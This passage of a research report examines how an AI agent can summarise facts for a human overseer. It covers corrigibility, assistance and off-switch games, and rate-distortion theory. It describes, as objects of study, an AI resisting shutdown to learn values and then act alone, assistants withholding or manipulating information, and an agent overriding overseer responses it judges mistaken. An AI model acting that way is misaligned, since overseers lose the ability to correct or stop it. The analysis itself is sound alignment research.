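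In earlier studies, researchers asked people to choose the important parts of a text without telling them what the summary was for. In 1961, Rath, Resnick and Savage asked people to select the most representative sentences from magazine articles and found little agreement. When some of the participants repeated the task weeks later, they chose only a little over half of their original sentences again. In 1997, Salton and colleagues had pairs of people separately select the most important paragraphs of encyclopedia articles, and the two selections overlapped by 46% on average.

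These results are only weak evidence that different readers need different summaries. The people who disagreed with their own choices from a few weeks earlier had presumably not changed their values. An article may contain many sentences that are about equally representative, so that people choose among them almost at random and lose little by choosing differently.

A more direct approach is to give readers a task and see how well they do it. In SUMMAC, a 1998 American government evaluation, people judged whether documents were relevant to a given topic. With summaries averaging 17% of the original length, they worked almost twice as fast as with the full documents, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. These summaries were written with the topic in mind, so the result shows how much a writer can leave out when the purpose is known, but not how badly readers would have done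 with a summary written for another topic.

Readers' preferences can't reliably replace such a test. Law and colleagues (2005) showed staff in a neonatal intensive care unit either graphs of a baby's vital signs or text summaries written by experts. The staff preferred the graphs but chose better actions after reading the text. An ideal reader would always prefer the summary that leads to better decisions. So evidence that two groups prefer different summaries doesn't show that either group would decide worse with the other's.

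Recent work with language models has shown that summaries change what people decide. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The summaries tended to be more favourable than the reviews. The effect is large, but the experiment did not independently measure which purchases would have been good. The participants also all faced the same kind of choice, so the result is more about slanted summaries than about summaries written for the wrong reader. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), which compared company documents with their summaries, also measured changes in judgement, and its readers were models rather than people.

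To measure the harm from a mismatched summary, an experimenter would have to assign each person one of two goals, with a payoff for each decision. Some people would receive a summary written for their own goal, some a summary of the same length written for the other goal, and some the full document. In the cash example, ideal lenders would earn 2/3 on average with their own summary and 1/3 with the investor's. The gap might be smaller for real lenders if the lender's summary was hard to understand, or larger if they misread the investor's. The experimenter could also ask people which summary they preferred and check whether their preferences matched the payoffs.

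In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman (2025) provide a way to score such an experiment. They calculate how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from a signal beyond what the person's own decisions already reflect. A summary that repeats what a doctor has seen on a scan would add nothing by this measure, even if it was informative on its own. They used the method to design explanations of an AI system's predictions, emphasising what the person is missing. In their experiment, these explanations reduced people's errors more than a standard kind of explanation.

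Guo and colleagues also compare signals across many decision problems, for use when nobody is sure which payoffs apply. The comparison is manageable when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether a patient has a disease, because it is enough to compare the signals for readers choosing between two actions. That is not enough when there are more possible outcomes, as the example of the three dam sites showed.

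## Must an agent know the overseer's values before it can write the summary?

An accounting board can name its readers but can't buy shares or make loans for them. An AI agent, on the other hand, can often carry out the decision it is asking about. If it already knows what the overseer wants, it seems to have no reason to write a summary and wait for an answer. The circularity argument can be set out in four steps:

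1. When a summary must leave something out, the best one depends on the overseer's utility function.
2. The agent must therefore know that utility function before it can write the best summary.
3. An agent that knows the utility function and the facts can work out the best action itself.
4. Asking the overseer therefore adds nothing.

Carey and Everitt (2023) encounter this problem in *Human Control* while designing an agent that obeys instructions to shut down. They want the agent to keep its overseer *vigilant*. A vigilant overseer requests a shutdown whenever their information implies that they would be better off with one. Whether they would be better off depends on their utility function, so an algorithm that guarantees vigilance needs that function as an input. But a designer who had the function could build an agent that maximised it, and Carey and Everitt write that instruction would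 then be unnecessary, or at least much less useful.

The last two steps hold up well if the only aim is to get the best outcome. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a person and an AI assistant who want the same thing but have different information. They prove that if one of the two knows everything the other knows, the pair loses nothing by leaving the decision to the better-informed one. An agent that knows both the facts and the overseer's values is the better-informed one, and its best summary reduces to a recommendation. The weak point in the argument is the claim that the agent must know the whole utility function.

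### The valet and the billionaire

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, raises a similar objection to corrigibility, which he describes roughly as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and asks his valet to bring the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the will by putting the best photos of one grandnephew on top. A representative selection would be better. Better still, the valet could ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use, and choose representative photos that bear on them.

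This advice is not enough when the billionaire's account of himself is unreliable. Suppose he says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery. The valet could gently coax him into admitting it, but must decide whether to do that, and whether to include photos that show flattery if the coaxing fails. If the billionaire is becoming senile, the valet must also decide whether to serve the man as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he wrongly remembers himself.

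In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong concludes that a powerful agent making long-term decisions cannot be corrigible in a strong sense without working out what people really value. He argues that corrigibility adds little once the agent has done this. But he concedes that the agent might only need to find a range of acceptable outcomes and aim for somewhere inside it. Or it might discover that the person should value "what's hidden in this safe" without knowing what the safe contains. It would then know how the person's values depend on further evidence, but not what those values are. Armstrong thinks the agent would still have done almost all the work of finding them, and asks why it shouldn't go on to maximise them directly.

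A range of acceptable outcomes may be enough for writing a summary, but it doesn't always give the agent a reason to ask the overseer. For the dam, the both-good summary might fall within the range, since it leaves none of Readers A, B and C with a regret above 0.25. But all three readers approve the dam after "yes" and reject it after "no", so the agent could apply that rule itself and each reader would do equally well. If every possible overseer would respond to each message the same way, the agent can predict the response and gains nothing by waiting for it.

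In the case of Armstrong's safe, the agent seems to have a better reason to ask, because the overseer may know what the safe contains. The agent could then find out which facts the decision depends on, report them, and let the overseer supply the rest.

### Knowing the question but not the answer

An overseer's values determine both *relevance* (which facts the choice depends on) and *direction* (which answer the overseer hopes for). The dam example can show which of these the agent needs to know. The calculations below are original to this report.

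Suppose the agent knows that the overseer cares only about the budget. With probability $q$, which is at least one half, the overseer wants the dam to be within budget, like Reader A. Otherwise they want it to be over budget, as a contractor who earns a share of the costs might. This second kind of overseer gains 1 by approving a dam that is over budget and loses 1 by approving one that is within budget.

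If the agent acts alone, it should approve the dam when it is within budget. The first kind of overseer then gets 0.5 on average and the second kind gets −0.5, so acting alone is worth

$$0.5q-0.5(1-q)=q-0.5.$$

If the agent instead sends the Cost summary and lets the overseer decide, either kind of overseer gets 0.5. Asking therefore gains $1-q$ over acting alone. When $q$ is 0.9, for example, acting alone yields 0.4 and asking yields 0.5. Cost is the best one-bit summary for both kinds of overseer, so the agent can write it without knowing which kind it has.

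Now suppose the agent knows the direction but not the relevance. With probability $p$, again at least one half, the overseer is Reader A, who wants the dam within budget. Otherwise the overseer is Reader B, who wants the habitat spared. An agent that acts alone should approve the dam when it is within budget, which is worth 0.5 to A and nothing to B, or $0.5p$ on average. The Cost summary has the same average value. No other one-bit summary does better, because the values of a one-bit summary to A and B never add up to more than 0.5.

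| What the agent knows | Acting alone | Best one-bit summary | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance but not direction | $q-0.5$ | $0.5$ | $1-q$ |
| Direction but not relevance | $0.5p$ | $0.5p$ | $0$ |

The charge of circularity therefore fails when the agent knows which fact matters, and holds when it has only one bit and doesn't know which fact to report. A longer summary would help. With three messages, the agent can say that the dam is over budget or, if it is within budget, whether the habitat survives. This is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, so asking gains $0.25(1-p)$. With four messages, the agent can report the full facts, and the gain is $0.5(1-p)$. The agent could also ask the overseer which fact matters before writing the summary.

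Asking the overseer can help only if possible overseers would respond differently to the same message, but even then it may not. Suppose the agent uses its one bit to report whether the dam is both within budget and destructive to the habitat. A approves on "yes" and rejects on "no", while B does the opposite. The summary is still worth only 0.25 to each, no more than the agent achieves alone.

Asking the overseer can also help an agent that knows the relevance and the direction but not how cautious the overseer is. In the drilling example, suppose the overseer is equally likely to be a reader who builds if the probability of sound rock is above 0.5 or a more cautious one who builds only if it is above 0.95. An agent acting alone should build only if all ten tests pass, because a mistake would be so bad for the cautious reader. This is worth about 0.14 on average. If the agent instead reports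 whether at least eight tests passed, the less cautious reader builds after a "yes" and the cautious reader refuses, which raises the average value to about 0.19. The report is useless to the cautious reader, but it lets the agent help the less cautious one without building against the cautious reader's wishes.

These figures assume that asking is free and that the overseer makes no mistakes. If the overseer responds wrongly to Cost with probability $e$, asking is worth $0.5-e$ instead of 0.5. Asking then beats acting alone only if $e < 1-q$, that is, if the overseer is less likely to make a mistake than the agent is to be wrong about what the overseer wants.

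### Assistance games

Researchers study agents in this position using *assistance games*. In these games, a person and an AI assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to learn it (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists two of the principles behind these games: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

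In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a simple version of this question called the off-switch game. The assistant can carry out a proposed action, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Only the person knows whether the action would be good for them. If the action could be good or bad, the assistant does best to wait.

This result assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows, but summaries are meant to help people who know less. Garber and colleagues drop the assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files from a computer that runs either version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs:

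| Person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should run the code on version 2.0 but not on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. They can raise the average to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for version 2.0. This is the highest average they can achieve without another way to communicate. If the assistant could send one bit to indicate which code it had, the person could run the code only when it matched the system, and the average would be 2.

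Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the pair loses nothing by leaving the decision to the person. More communication never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, but adding a limited channel can make the assistant defer less often. A designer who gives an agent space for a short report should therefore not assume that the agent will consult its overseer more.

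An assistant that shares the person's goal may also have reasons to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues define *interference* using the idea behind the Blackwell order. An assistant interferes if it chooses an action that gives the person less information than another action would, although both have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons why an assistant might do this:

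- It may have private information that it can communicate only by changing what the person sees. The pair always has an equally good solution in which the assistant's overall policy doesn't interfere, but that solution may require an unnatural code between them.
- If the person just chooses whatever has the best immediate result, the assistant may restrict what they see to learn about their preferences from the choice.
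- If the person makes more mistakes when given complete information, the assistant may leave some out to make the decision easier.

The assistant's second reason for manipulating the report no longer applies if the person can tell it what they prefer. It was manipulating the report only because it had no better way to ask about their values.

Most of these examples are tiny, and finding the best pair of strategies is very hard in general. However, *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach to assistance games, and reports that it helped people effectively in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. *The Oversight Game* itself studies when to use a limited amount of human oversight, rather than how to infer what the person wants. An agent built this way would still need to decide what to tell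 the overseer when it asked for oversight.

### When the agent has learned enough

Asking is valuable in an assistance game because the agent is uncertain about the overseer's values, but each answer reduces that uncertainty. In the dam example, if the overseer never makes mistakes, the agent can learn from a single answer whether they want dams within budget. If the same overseer then has to decide about a second dam, $q$ is 1 and the agent gains nothing by asking.

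Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes this difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to CHAI, the Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell. CHAI proposes making an AI uncertain about human preferences so that it will accept correction. MIRI objects that the AI may prefer to learn those preferences and then act on its own.

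Arbital's example has three possible utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$. The AI starts to optimise $U_1$, sees its programmers approach the off switch, and concludes that $U_1$ is wrong. It now considers $U_2$ and $U_3$ equally likely. Let $u$ be the outcome if it optimises the average of the two, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the outcomes that humans would produce if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were correct. The AI prefers to be shut down when

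$$\tfrac12 U_2(u)+\tfrac12 U_3(u) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2)+\tfrac12 U_3(v_3).$$

This can be true even if humans are much less capable than the AI, because they know which function to optimise and the AI has to compromise. But the AI could also avoid the shutdown, observe people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimise that function. If it expects to do better this way, it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain.

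Making the correct function impossible to learn doesn't solve the problem. The AI has a reason to defer only if it believes human behaviour reflects the correct function, and in that case it can learn about the function from that behaviour. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as though it had a fixed utility function.

Extending the dam example shows how this could happen with summaries. Suppose an overseer judges a series of dams using Cost and responds wrongly one time in ten. The agent first thinks the overseer is equally likely to want dams within budget or over budget, so it should leave the decision to them. After one response suggesting they want dams within budget, $q$ is 0.9, and the agent does as well alone as by following the overseer's next response. After two such responses, $q$ is about 0.99. If the third response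 points the other way, $q$ falls only to 0.9, so the agent would treat that response as a mistake and approve a within-budget dam anyway.

If the agent's assumptions are right, this is a sensible way to help someone who makes occasional mistakes. But the overseer may have values the agent never considered. Suppose the overseer is Reader C, who wants a dam only if it is within budget and spares the habitat. C rejects every dam that Cost reports as over budget, and the agent counts each rejection as evidence that C wants dams within budget. When Cost reports that a dam is within budget, C is indifferent and may well approve it. The agent grows more confident and never learns about C's concern for the habitat, because its reports don't mention the habitat. Once it starts to act alone, it approves dams that C would have rejected if told the full facts.

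Arbital makes a similar point about the AI's starting assumptions. If learning from all the available evidence would lead the AI to a utility function far from the one its designers intended, it has the same incentive to resist correction as an AI that began with the wrong function, and an incentive to stop its designers from changing those assumptions. Carey and Everitt note that an inaccurate prior or a less rational human can cause an assistance-game agent to ignore instructions. An agent's estimate of the value of asking is therefore least reliable when its model of the overseer is wrong, which is also when it most needs to consult the overseer.

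### What asking protects

Even when the agent is right about the overseer's values, asking can protect the overseer's ability to change their mind. Turner proposed a property called *non-obstruction* that captures this. An agent is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on wouldn't leave the person worse off, whichever of those goals they had. The set can include goals the person doesn't actually have.

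In the dam example, an overseer with no agent and no information can get 0 by rejecting the dam. If the agent approves every dam that is within budget, an overseer who wants dams within budget gets 0.5, but one who wants them over budget gets −0.5. The agent therefore obstructs the second goal, even if it is nearly certain that the overseer has the first. If the agent instead sends Cost and lets the overseer decide, the overseer gets 0.5 with either goal, so the agent obstructs neither.

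However, non-obstruction doesn't help the agent choose a summary, because no honest summary leaves an ideal reader worse off than they would be with no information. Even Match is non-obstructive, although it is worthless to A, B and C. Non-obstruction is a reason to let the overseer decide, but the agent still has to choose what to report.

Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction for an agent that can be shut down, and compare two ways to keep such an agent under control. The agent can follow the person's informed instructions, or it can work out for itself when the person would want a shutdown. An agent can produce the right outcome every time and still leave the person with no control. In their example, a chatbot's user may or may not value the conversation. One version of the chatbot manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever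 the user would benefit, because it has worked out what they value. But if the user changed and simply wanted to be obeyed, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. This weakens the conclusion that asking adds nothing when the agent already knows the overseer's values. Asking may not improve the expected outcome, but it still lets the overseer stop the agent if those values change.

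The protection is limited because vigilance depends on the information the overseer has. Carey and Everitt point out that an overseer who knows almost nothing can be vigilant by always requesting a shutdown. A better summary lets the overseer remain vigilant with fewer unnecessary shutdowns. Carey and Everitt suggest several ways to get closer to this without knowing the overseer's exact utility function, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan or training the agent to explain its consequences. They expect some of these methods to fall short of the guarantee their theorem requires.

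### Judging what the agent is trying to do

In the comments on Armstrong's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested judging the agent by what it is trying to do. Armstrong had argued that corrigibility must be defined by what a person ends up believing and valuing, which brings in their true values. Christiano said he would object if an AI held a conversation in order to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation was. He could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve, tell it not to influence him in ways he didn't endorse, and check its answers for inconsistencies. An AI that continued regardless would have to disobey him openly or keep up an elaborate set of lies.

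In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that an agent needs only a rough idea of people's preferences to predict that they don't want to be lied to, or that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button. It can also predict that they would like it to understand their preferences better. He therefore expects agents that start out close enough to corrigible to become more so. By contrast, he argues, an agent that cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values could become an adversary if their values differed slightly.

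Christiano's test would catch a valet who arranged the photos to favour one nephew, but it is less useful for choosing between two honest summaries. An agent sincerely trying to help the dam's overseer may know that the overseer doesn't want to be misled and still not know whether to report the budget or the habitat, although its good intentions give it a reason to find out.

Armstrong replied that it is easy to mislead a person with true answers. A scheming valet who was asked what he was trying to achieve could truthfully say that he was helping a billionaire write his will. Armstrong also thought that the test would not help much when the AI has to determine the person's preferences. In his example, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. The AI could draw his attention to administrative costs, animals, health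 or his own community, and any of these would fit his present values.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, argued that most of these choices could be corrigible, depending on the AI's reasons. It would be acceptable for the AI to emphasise administrative costs because it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal, but not because focusing on these costs would make charities easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, Shah added, the AI would list the approaches that might convince the billionaire and ask which he endorsed.

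Wei Dai objected that an AI could change a person's values by mistake while being entirely honest. Suppose it believes Christiano should value something he doesn't, and offers to explain the best arguments on both sides. If it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and works hard to make its explanation easy to follow, the explanation may be very convincing. Christiano could ask many questions, receive honest answers and still be persuaded of something false. Wei Dai noted that the same could happen with a factual belief or a plan of action, and worried that such small errors could accumulate.

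Christiano agreed that protecting people from such drift is an open problem, but considered it separate from corrigibility and less urgent. He wanted an AI that tries to help people the way they want to be helped, and did not expect it to remove all risk of moral error. His position is reasonable if an overseer can correct mistakes later. It is less convincing when a summary leads to an irreversible decision, such as building a dam, because an honest error in choosing the facts can then do as much damage as a deliberate one.

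### Values that the summary helps to form

The value of a summary, as defined so far, depends on a utility function that stays the same while the reader takes in the message. Many apparent changes of mind fit this assumption. An overseer who has always cared about wildlife may support a dam until they learn that it threatens a habitat, which changes their beliefs about the state but not their utility function. But people sometimes decide what matters to them only as they read about the options, as Armstrong's charitable billionaire might.

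Suppose an overseer hasn't decided whether to judge dams by cost or by their effect on wildlife, and will adopt whichever concern the summary mentions. A summary about cost and a summary about habitat would then each be the best possible one according to the values it produces. The agent can't choose between them by asking the overseer afterwards whether the summary was useful, because the overseer would say yes either way.

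*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related objection to assistance games, which assume that the person has a utility function for the assistant to discover. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. If Berlin is right, the "true utility function" may not exist. An assistant that assigns probabilities to many possible utility functions can represent uncertainty about which one the person has, but not the possibility that the person has none.

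The same difficulty came up in the discussion under Armstrong's post, over whether an agent should be corrigible to the person as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano chose the present person because he thought a nearly corrigible agent would tend to become more corrigible only in that case. Wei Dai pointed out that the agent can change the present person's values, so its actions can change the standard used to judge it.

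*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 post by Steven Byrnes, reviews attempts to separate good counsel from manipulation and finds none that would solve the problem for the kind of AI he studies. One proposal, from Max Harms, is to penalise any difference between the person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage even harmless discussions of philosophy. Byrnes objects that plain facts can also change what people want, although he later added that he may have overstated this.

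Another proposal is that the AI should supply information without caring what the person concludes. Byrnes thinks such an AI would explain things badly. A teacher explaining a difficult truth has to notice where the student is confused and look for a better explanation, which means trying to influence what the student believes. An agent writing a short report faces the same difficulty, because it has to consider what the overseer will understand from the report when choosing what to include.

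A third standard, which Byrnes thinks is worth considering, is what the person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. By this standard, an agent counsels the person if it moves them towards that conclusion and manipulates them if it moves them away from it. If the undecided overseer would eventually conclude, like Reader C, that a dam must both stay within budget and spare the habitat, the agent should send the both-good summary. But the agent would have to predict the result of reflection that has never happened, which is harder than learning what the overseer wants today.

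## Can the overseer's questions supply what the agent does not know?

An agent may be unable to predict what an overseer would conclude after long reflection, but it can ask what they want to know today. Suppose the dam's overseer is either Reader A, who cares only about the budget, or Reader B, who cares only about the habitat, and the agent assigns probability $p \geq 0.5$ to A. If the agent can send only one bit and doesn't ask, it can do no better than $0.5p$ in expectation. If it first asks "cost or habitat?", it can send Cost to A and Habitat to B, and either reader gets 0.5, as much as they would get from the full facts. Asking therefore gains $0.5(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.05 if the agent was already 90% sure that the overseer was A.

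In this exchange, the overseer sends one bit and the agent sends one back. A full report would also take two bits, but the overseer would have to read twice as much. The saving grows with the number of facts. If there are ten independent yes-or-no facts and the overseer cares about one of them, naming it takes about 3.3 bits and the agent's reply takes 1, compared with 10 bits for a full report.

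If the overseer answers "cost", the agent learns that cost matters but not whether a higher cost counts for or against an option, so the answer doesn't revive the circularity argument. An agent that is unsure which way cost counts still does better to send Cost than to act alone.

If the overseer could also be Reader C, who wants the dam only if both facts are good, and all three readers are equally likely, a complete answer carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent doesn't ask, its best one-bit summary is Both-good, which is worth 0.25 on average. If it gets the answer, A and B each get 0.5 and C gets 0.25, an average of about 0.42.

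If the overseer can only answer yes or no, the gain depends on which question the agent asks. Asking "Do you care only about the budget?" raises the average to about 0.33, because A gets 0.5 from Cost, and B and C still get 0.25 from Both-good. Asking "Do you need both facts to be good?" doesn't raise the average, because C would have received Both-good anyway, and if the answer is no, the agent still can't tell A from B.

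Stating a whole utility function takes much more communication. Even an overseer who always gains or loses exactly 1 by approving the dam would need 4 bits to say which of 16 sets of states they want it in. With ten facts there are 1,024 states, so the answer takes 1,024 bits, about a hundred times as many as the agent would need to report the actual state. Language models often learn human preferences from comparisons between two options, and *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that each comparison conveys at most 1 bit. If the agent thought all these utility functions equally likely, the overseer would need to make at least 1,024 comparisons. Asking is efficient only when a short answer, such as the name of one fact, is enough.

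### Values that arrive at the last moment

*Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion* (Mahmood and Wagner, 2021) studies a version of this problem in which the writer learns what the reader wants only when it is time to write. An encoder and a decoder share a codebook, a numbered list of possible reconstructions of the data. The encoder then receives a sequence of $n$ symbols and the distortion measure, a table that gives how bad each error is. It sends the number of an entry whose average distortion is within the limit, and the decoder looks up that entry without learning the measure.

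One of their motivations is image compression. Some users like a decoder to add fine detail that makes a picture more pleasing, even if the detail doesn't match the original. Others would rather have a blurry picture. The system's designer may not know which kind of user it will have.

Mahmood and Wagner compare the length of the message with the minimum given by the rate-distortion function. For bounded distortion measures, and under some technical conditions, a randomly generated codebook exceeds this minimum on average by at most about

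$$\left(\frac{K}{2}+1\right)\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

nats per symbol, where $K$ is the number of different symbols in the reconstruction and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose an agent sends recommendations on 1,000 dams to Reader A, who will accept a wrong decision on one dam in ten. The minimum is about 530 bits. With two possible recommendations, $K$ is 2, so the excess is about 20 bits in total, ignoring smaller terms. This matches the best bound that Mahmood and Wagner cite for an encoder and decoder that both know the measure in advance.

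A simpler method shows why so few extra bits can be enough. If there are $m$ possible distortion measures, the designer can prepare a codebook for each, and the encoder can start its message with the number of the codebook it uses. This takes $\log_2 m$ bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand kinds of reader, however long the report is. There are infinitely many distortion measures, but for data of length $n$, many of them accept the same reconstructions and can be grouped together. Mahmood and Wagner prove that the number of these groups grows only as a power of $n$, so the encoder can identify the right group with few bits.

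A designer can therefore settle the format of an agent's reports before anyone knows who will read them. But the agent can't write a particular report without the distortion measure, which it needs to choose an entry from the codebook. Mahmood and Wagner's encoder is given the measure, whereas an agent has to get it from the overseer. In addition, their guarantee is for long sequences. For a single dam, naming one of two codebooks takes as many bits as the message itself, although an overseer who has just asked about cost doesn't need to be told which codebook the agent is using.

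### Extending a summary in stages

The agent could send every overseer the same short summary without asking anything first, then add to it when an overseer says what else they need. Equitz and Cover worked out when this wastes no bits in *Successive Refinement of Information* (1991). A problem is *successively refinable* if the first description is as good as any of its length, and the first description plus the addition is as good as any description of their combined length.

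Equitz and Cover prove that, for long sequences of independent data, refinement without waste is possible exactly when a best short description is a garbling of a best long one, meaning that someone could produce the short one from the long one without looking at the data again. This condition holds for any source with finitely many symbols if all errors are equally bad, and for normally distributed data if the loss is the squared error.

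The best short description of a single measurement can't always be extended into the best longer one, even when the measurement is normally distributed. The best one-bit description records whether the measurement is above or below the average. The best two-bit description also divides each half at about 0.98 standard deviations from the average. The best three-bit description has eight groups, and its boundary nearest to 0.98 is at about 1.05, so it can't be an extension of the two-bit description. To make the best use of three bits, the writer must know in advance that three will be available.

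Other problems are not refinable even for long sequences. Suppose a river is low, middling or high, with low and high equally likely, and the loss is the number of steps between the report and the truth. If the probability of a middling level is below about 17%, then for some pairs of budgets the best short description sometimes reports "middling" as a safe guess, but the best long description never does. Equitz and Cover show that nobody could then derive the short description from the long one.

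In *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression*, No and Weissman (2017) consider an opening message for a forecaster scored by logarithmic loss, followed by an addition for a reader with any other distortion measure. They prove that this problem is always successively refinable. An agent might therefore hope to open with the best message for the forecaster, which seems neutral, and learn the overseer's values later.

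The proof doesn't support this plan, because it constructs the opening by blurring the later reader's best message until it contains exactly the number of bits allowed. The forecaster doesn't care which facts those bits describe. No and Weissman also show that every successful opening has this form, so the agent must know what the later reader wants before writing the opening.

Suppose an agent has 100 dams to describe, each with the usual two facts, and can send 50 bits in its opening. The three openings below are equally good for the forecaster. Reader A then takes over and wants to know whether each dam is within budget.

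| Opening of 50 bits | Bits A still needs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 50 dams | 50 | 100 |
| Both facts for 25 dams | 75 | 125 |
| Habitat for 50 dams | 100 | 150 |

Only the budget opening wastes nothing, and for Reader B it would be the worst of the three.

No and Weissman prove that every compression problem with a fixed number of messages has a counterpart under logarithmic loss with the same best scheme. The counterpart still depends on the original reader's values, because the forecaster in it can state only the forecasts on a list calculated from the original distortion measure. The result therefore doesn't show that logarithmic loss is neutral.

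Refinement can also fail for a single reader whose values the agent knows. In the burst-pipe example, a fourth message switches the best summary from the floor to the wing. An agent that has already named the floor must still name the wing in full. The reader then receives one of 12 combinations, about 3.6 bits, when the wing alone, at 2 bits, would have been enough. Naming the floor first is useful only if the reader may have to act before learning the wing.

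When an overseer can answer quickly, it is better for the agent to ask before writing, because even a good compromise summary can use more bits than necessary. Suppose the agent sends Both-good and Reader A then asks about the budget. If Both-good was "yes", A needs nothing more, but if it was "no", A needs another bit. The average is 1.75 bits, compared with 1 bit if the agent had asked first.

### Who writes the menu?

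The question "cost or habitat?" leaves out other facts the overseer may care about. Suppose the reservoir also has an even chance of flooding a burial ground, and the overseer is Reader E, who wants the dam only if the graves survive. E gets 0 from either Cost or Habitat, but would get 0.5 from the full facts. E may not know there are graves to ask about. To offer E the right choice, the agent would have to know what E might care about, and it was asking because it didn't know that. Choosing which options to offer is therefore another problem of summarizing for an unknown reader.

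The agent could use the same menu for every dam, with an entry for each topic that any overseer has ever raised. That menu would reveal nothing about the particular dam, but it might have hundreds of entries. Or the agent could list only the topics where it found something notable. This menu would be shorter, but it would depend on the state, so it would itself be a summary. An overseer who saw no entry for graves, for example, might reasonably conclude that none were at risk. The agent would also have to decide what was notable.

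An overseer may also need an explanation before they can choose. For instance, filling a large reservoir can set off earthquakes, but listing "induced seismicity" on a menu won't help someone who has never heard of this. *Semantic Rate-Distortion* models communication between an AI and a person who draws fewer distinctions than it does. The paper derives a minimum penalty that no method of communicating can avoid, and that grows with the gap between them. It predicts how the penalty grows but doesn't give a figure for any particular model and person.

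Asking the same question more often doesn't help. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity, and argues that more data can't make up for a channel too narrow to convey the values it has to carry. In the dam example, E could answer "cost or habitat?" a thousand times, and the agent would learn nothing about the graves. It might find a pattern in the answers and grow confident that E cares about cost.

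The menu also has more influence over an overseer whose values are unsettled. In the comments on Armstrong's post about the valet, Wei Dai worried that if users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the direction, and the users might end up with values quite different from those they would have reached through their own reflection.

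Writing a menu of possible concerns takes less knowledge than writing a summary, because the agent needs to know only that some overseer might care about graves, not that this one does. Doubling the length of the menu adds only one bit to the answer, but the overseer has to read the menu, or search it by category, before answering. The agent can therefore solve the problem for concerns that are common among overseers, but not for a concern that neither it nor the overseer has thought of.

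### Ways around the menu

The agent could ask an open-ended question, such as "What would make you regret approving this dam?" E might reply that they would hate to destroy something people can't replace. An agent that understands what graves mean to people could then report on the burial ground, although E never mentioned it. The agent would need good general knowledge of human values, but not advance knowledge of which ones E held.

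An open question works less well when the overseer leaves out something important, as the billionaire did when he told his valet that he cared only about kindness. The agent can follow up by saying that the reservoir may flood a burial ground and asking whether that matters. But this uses some of the overseer's time on a fact the agent chose, so the agent has to guess which facts deserve a follow-up.

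The agent could also write several summaries, each labelled with the goal it serves, and let the overseer choose which to read. A reader who opens only the page headed "If you care about the budget" gets the same 0.5 as if the agent had asked, without waiting or revealing anything about their values. They can also open a second page and learn that a cheap dam would destroy a habitat, which may change their decision. The labels make clear that none of the summaries is meant to be neutral. But the agent still chooses the headings, so E won't find a page about graves unless the agent thought to include one.

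The agent could also give the overseer the full record. An overseer who suspects an omission could then check for it, but this does little for one who is short of time and suspects nothing. If one page in 10,000 mentions the burial ground and the overseer reads 50 pages at random, they have a 0.5% chance of seeing it. A search tool would find the page immediately, but only if the overseer thought to search for graves.

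The record is more useful when many people can read it. If 200 people each read 50 pages at random, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them sees the page, and if they divide the record among themselves, one of them is certain to see it. A reader who cares about graves is also more likely to recognize that it matters. For a public decision such as a dam, people who read the published record can raise concerns that neither the agent nor the overseer anticipated, if they have time to object before construction starts. An overseer who must approve an agent's next step within ten minutes doesn't have the help of these readers.

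### How the cost grows with the number of tasks

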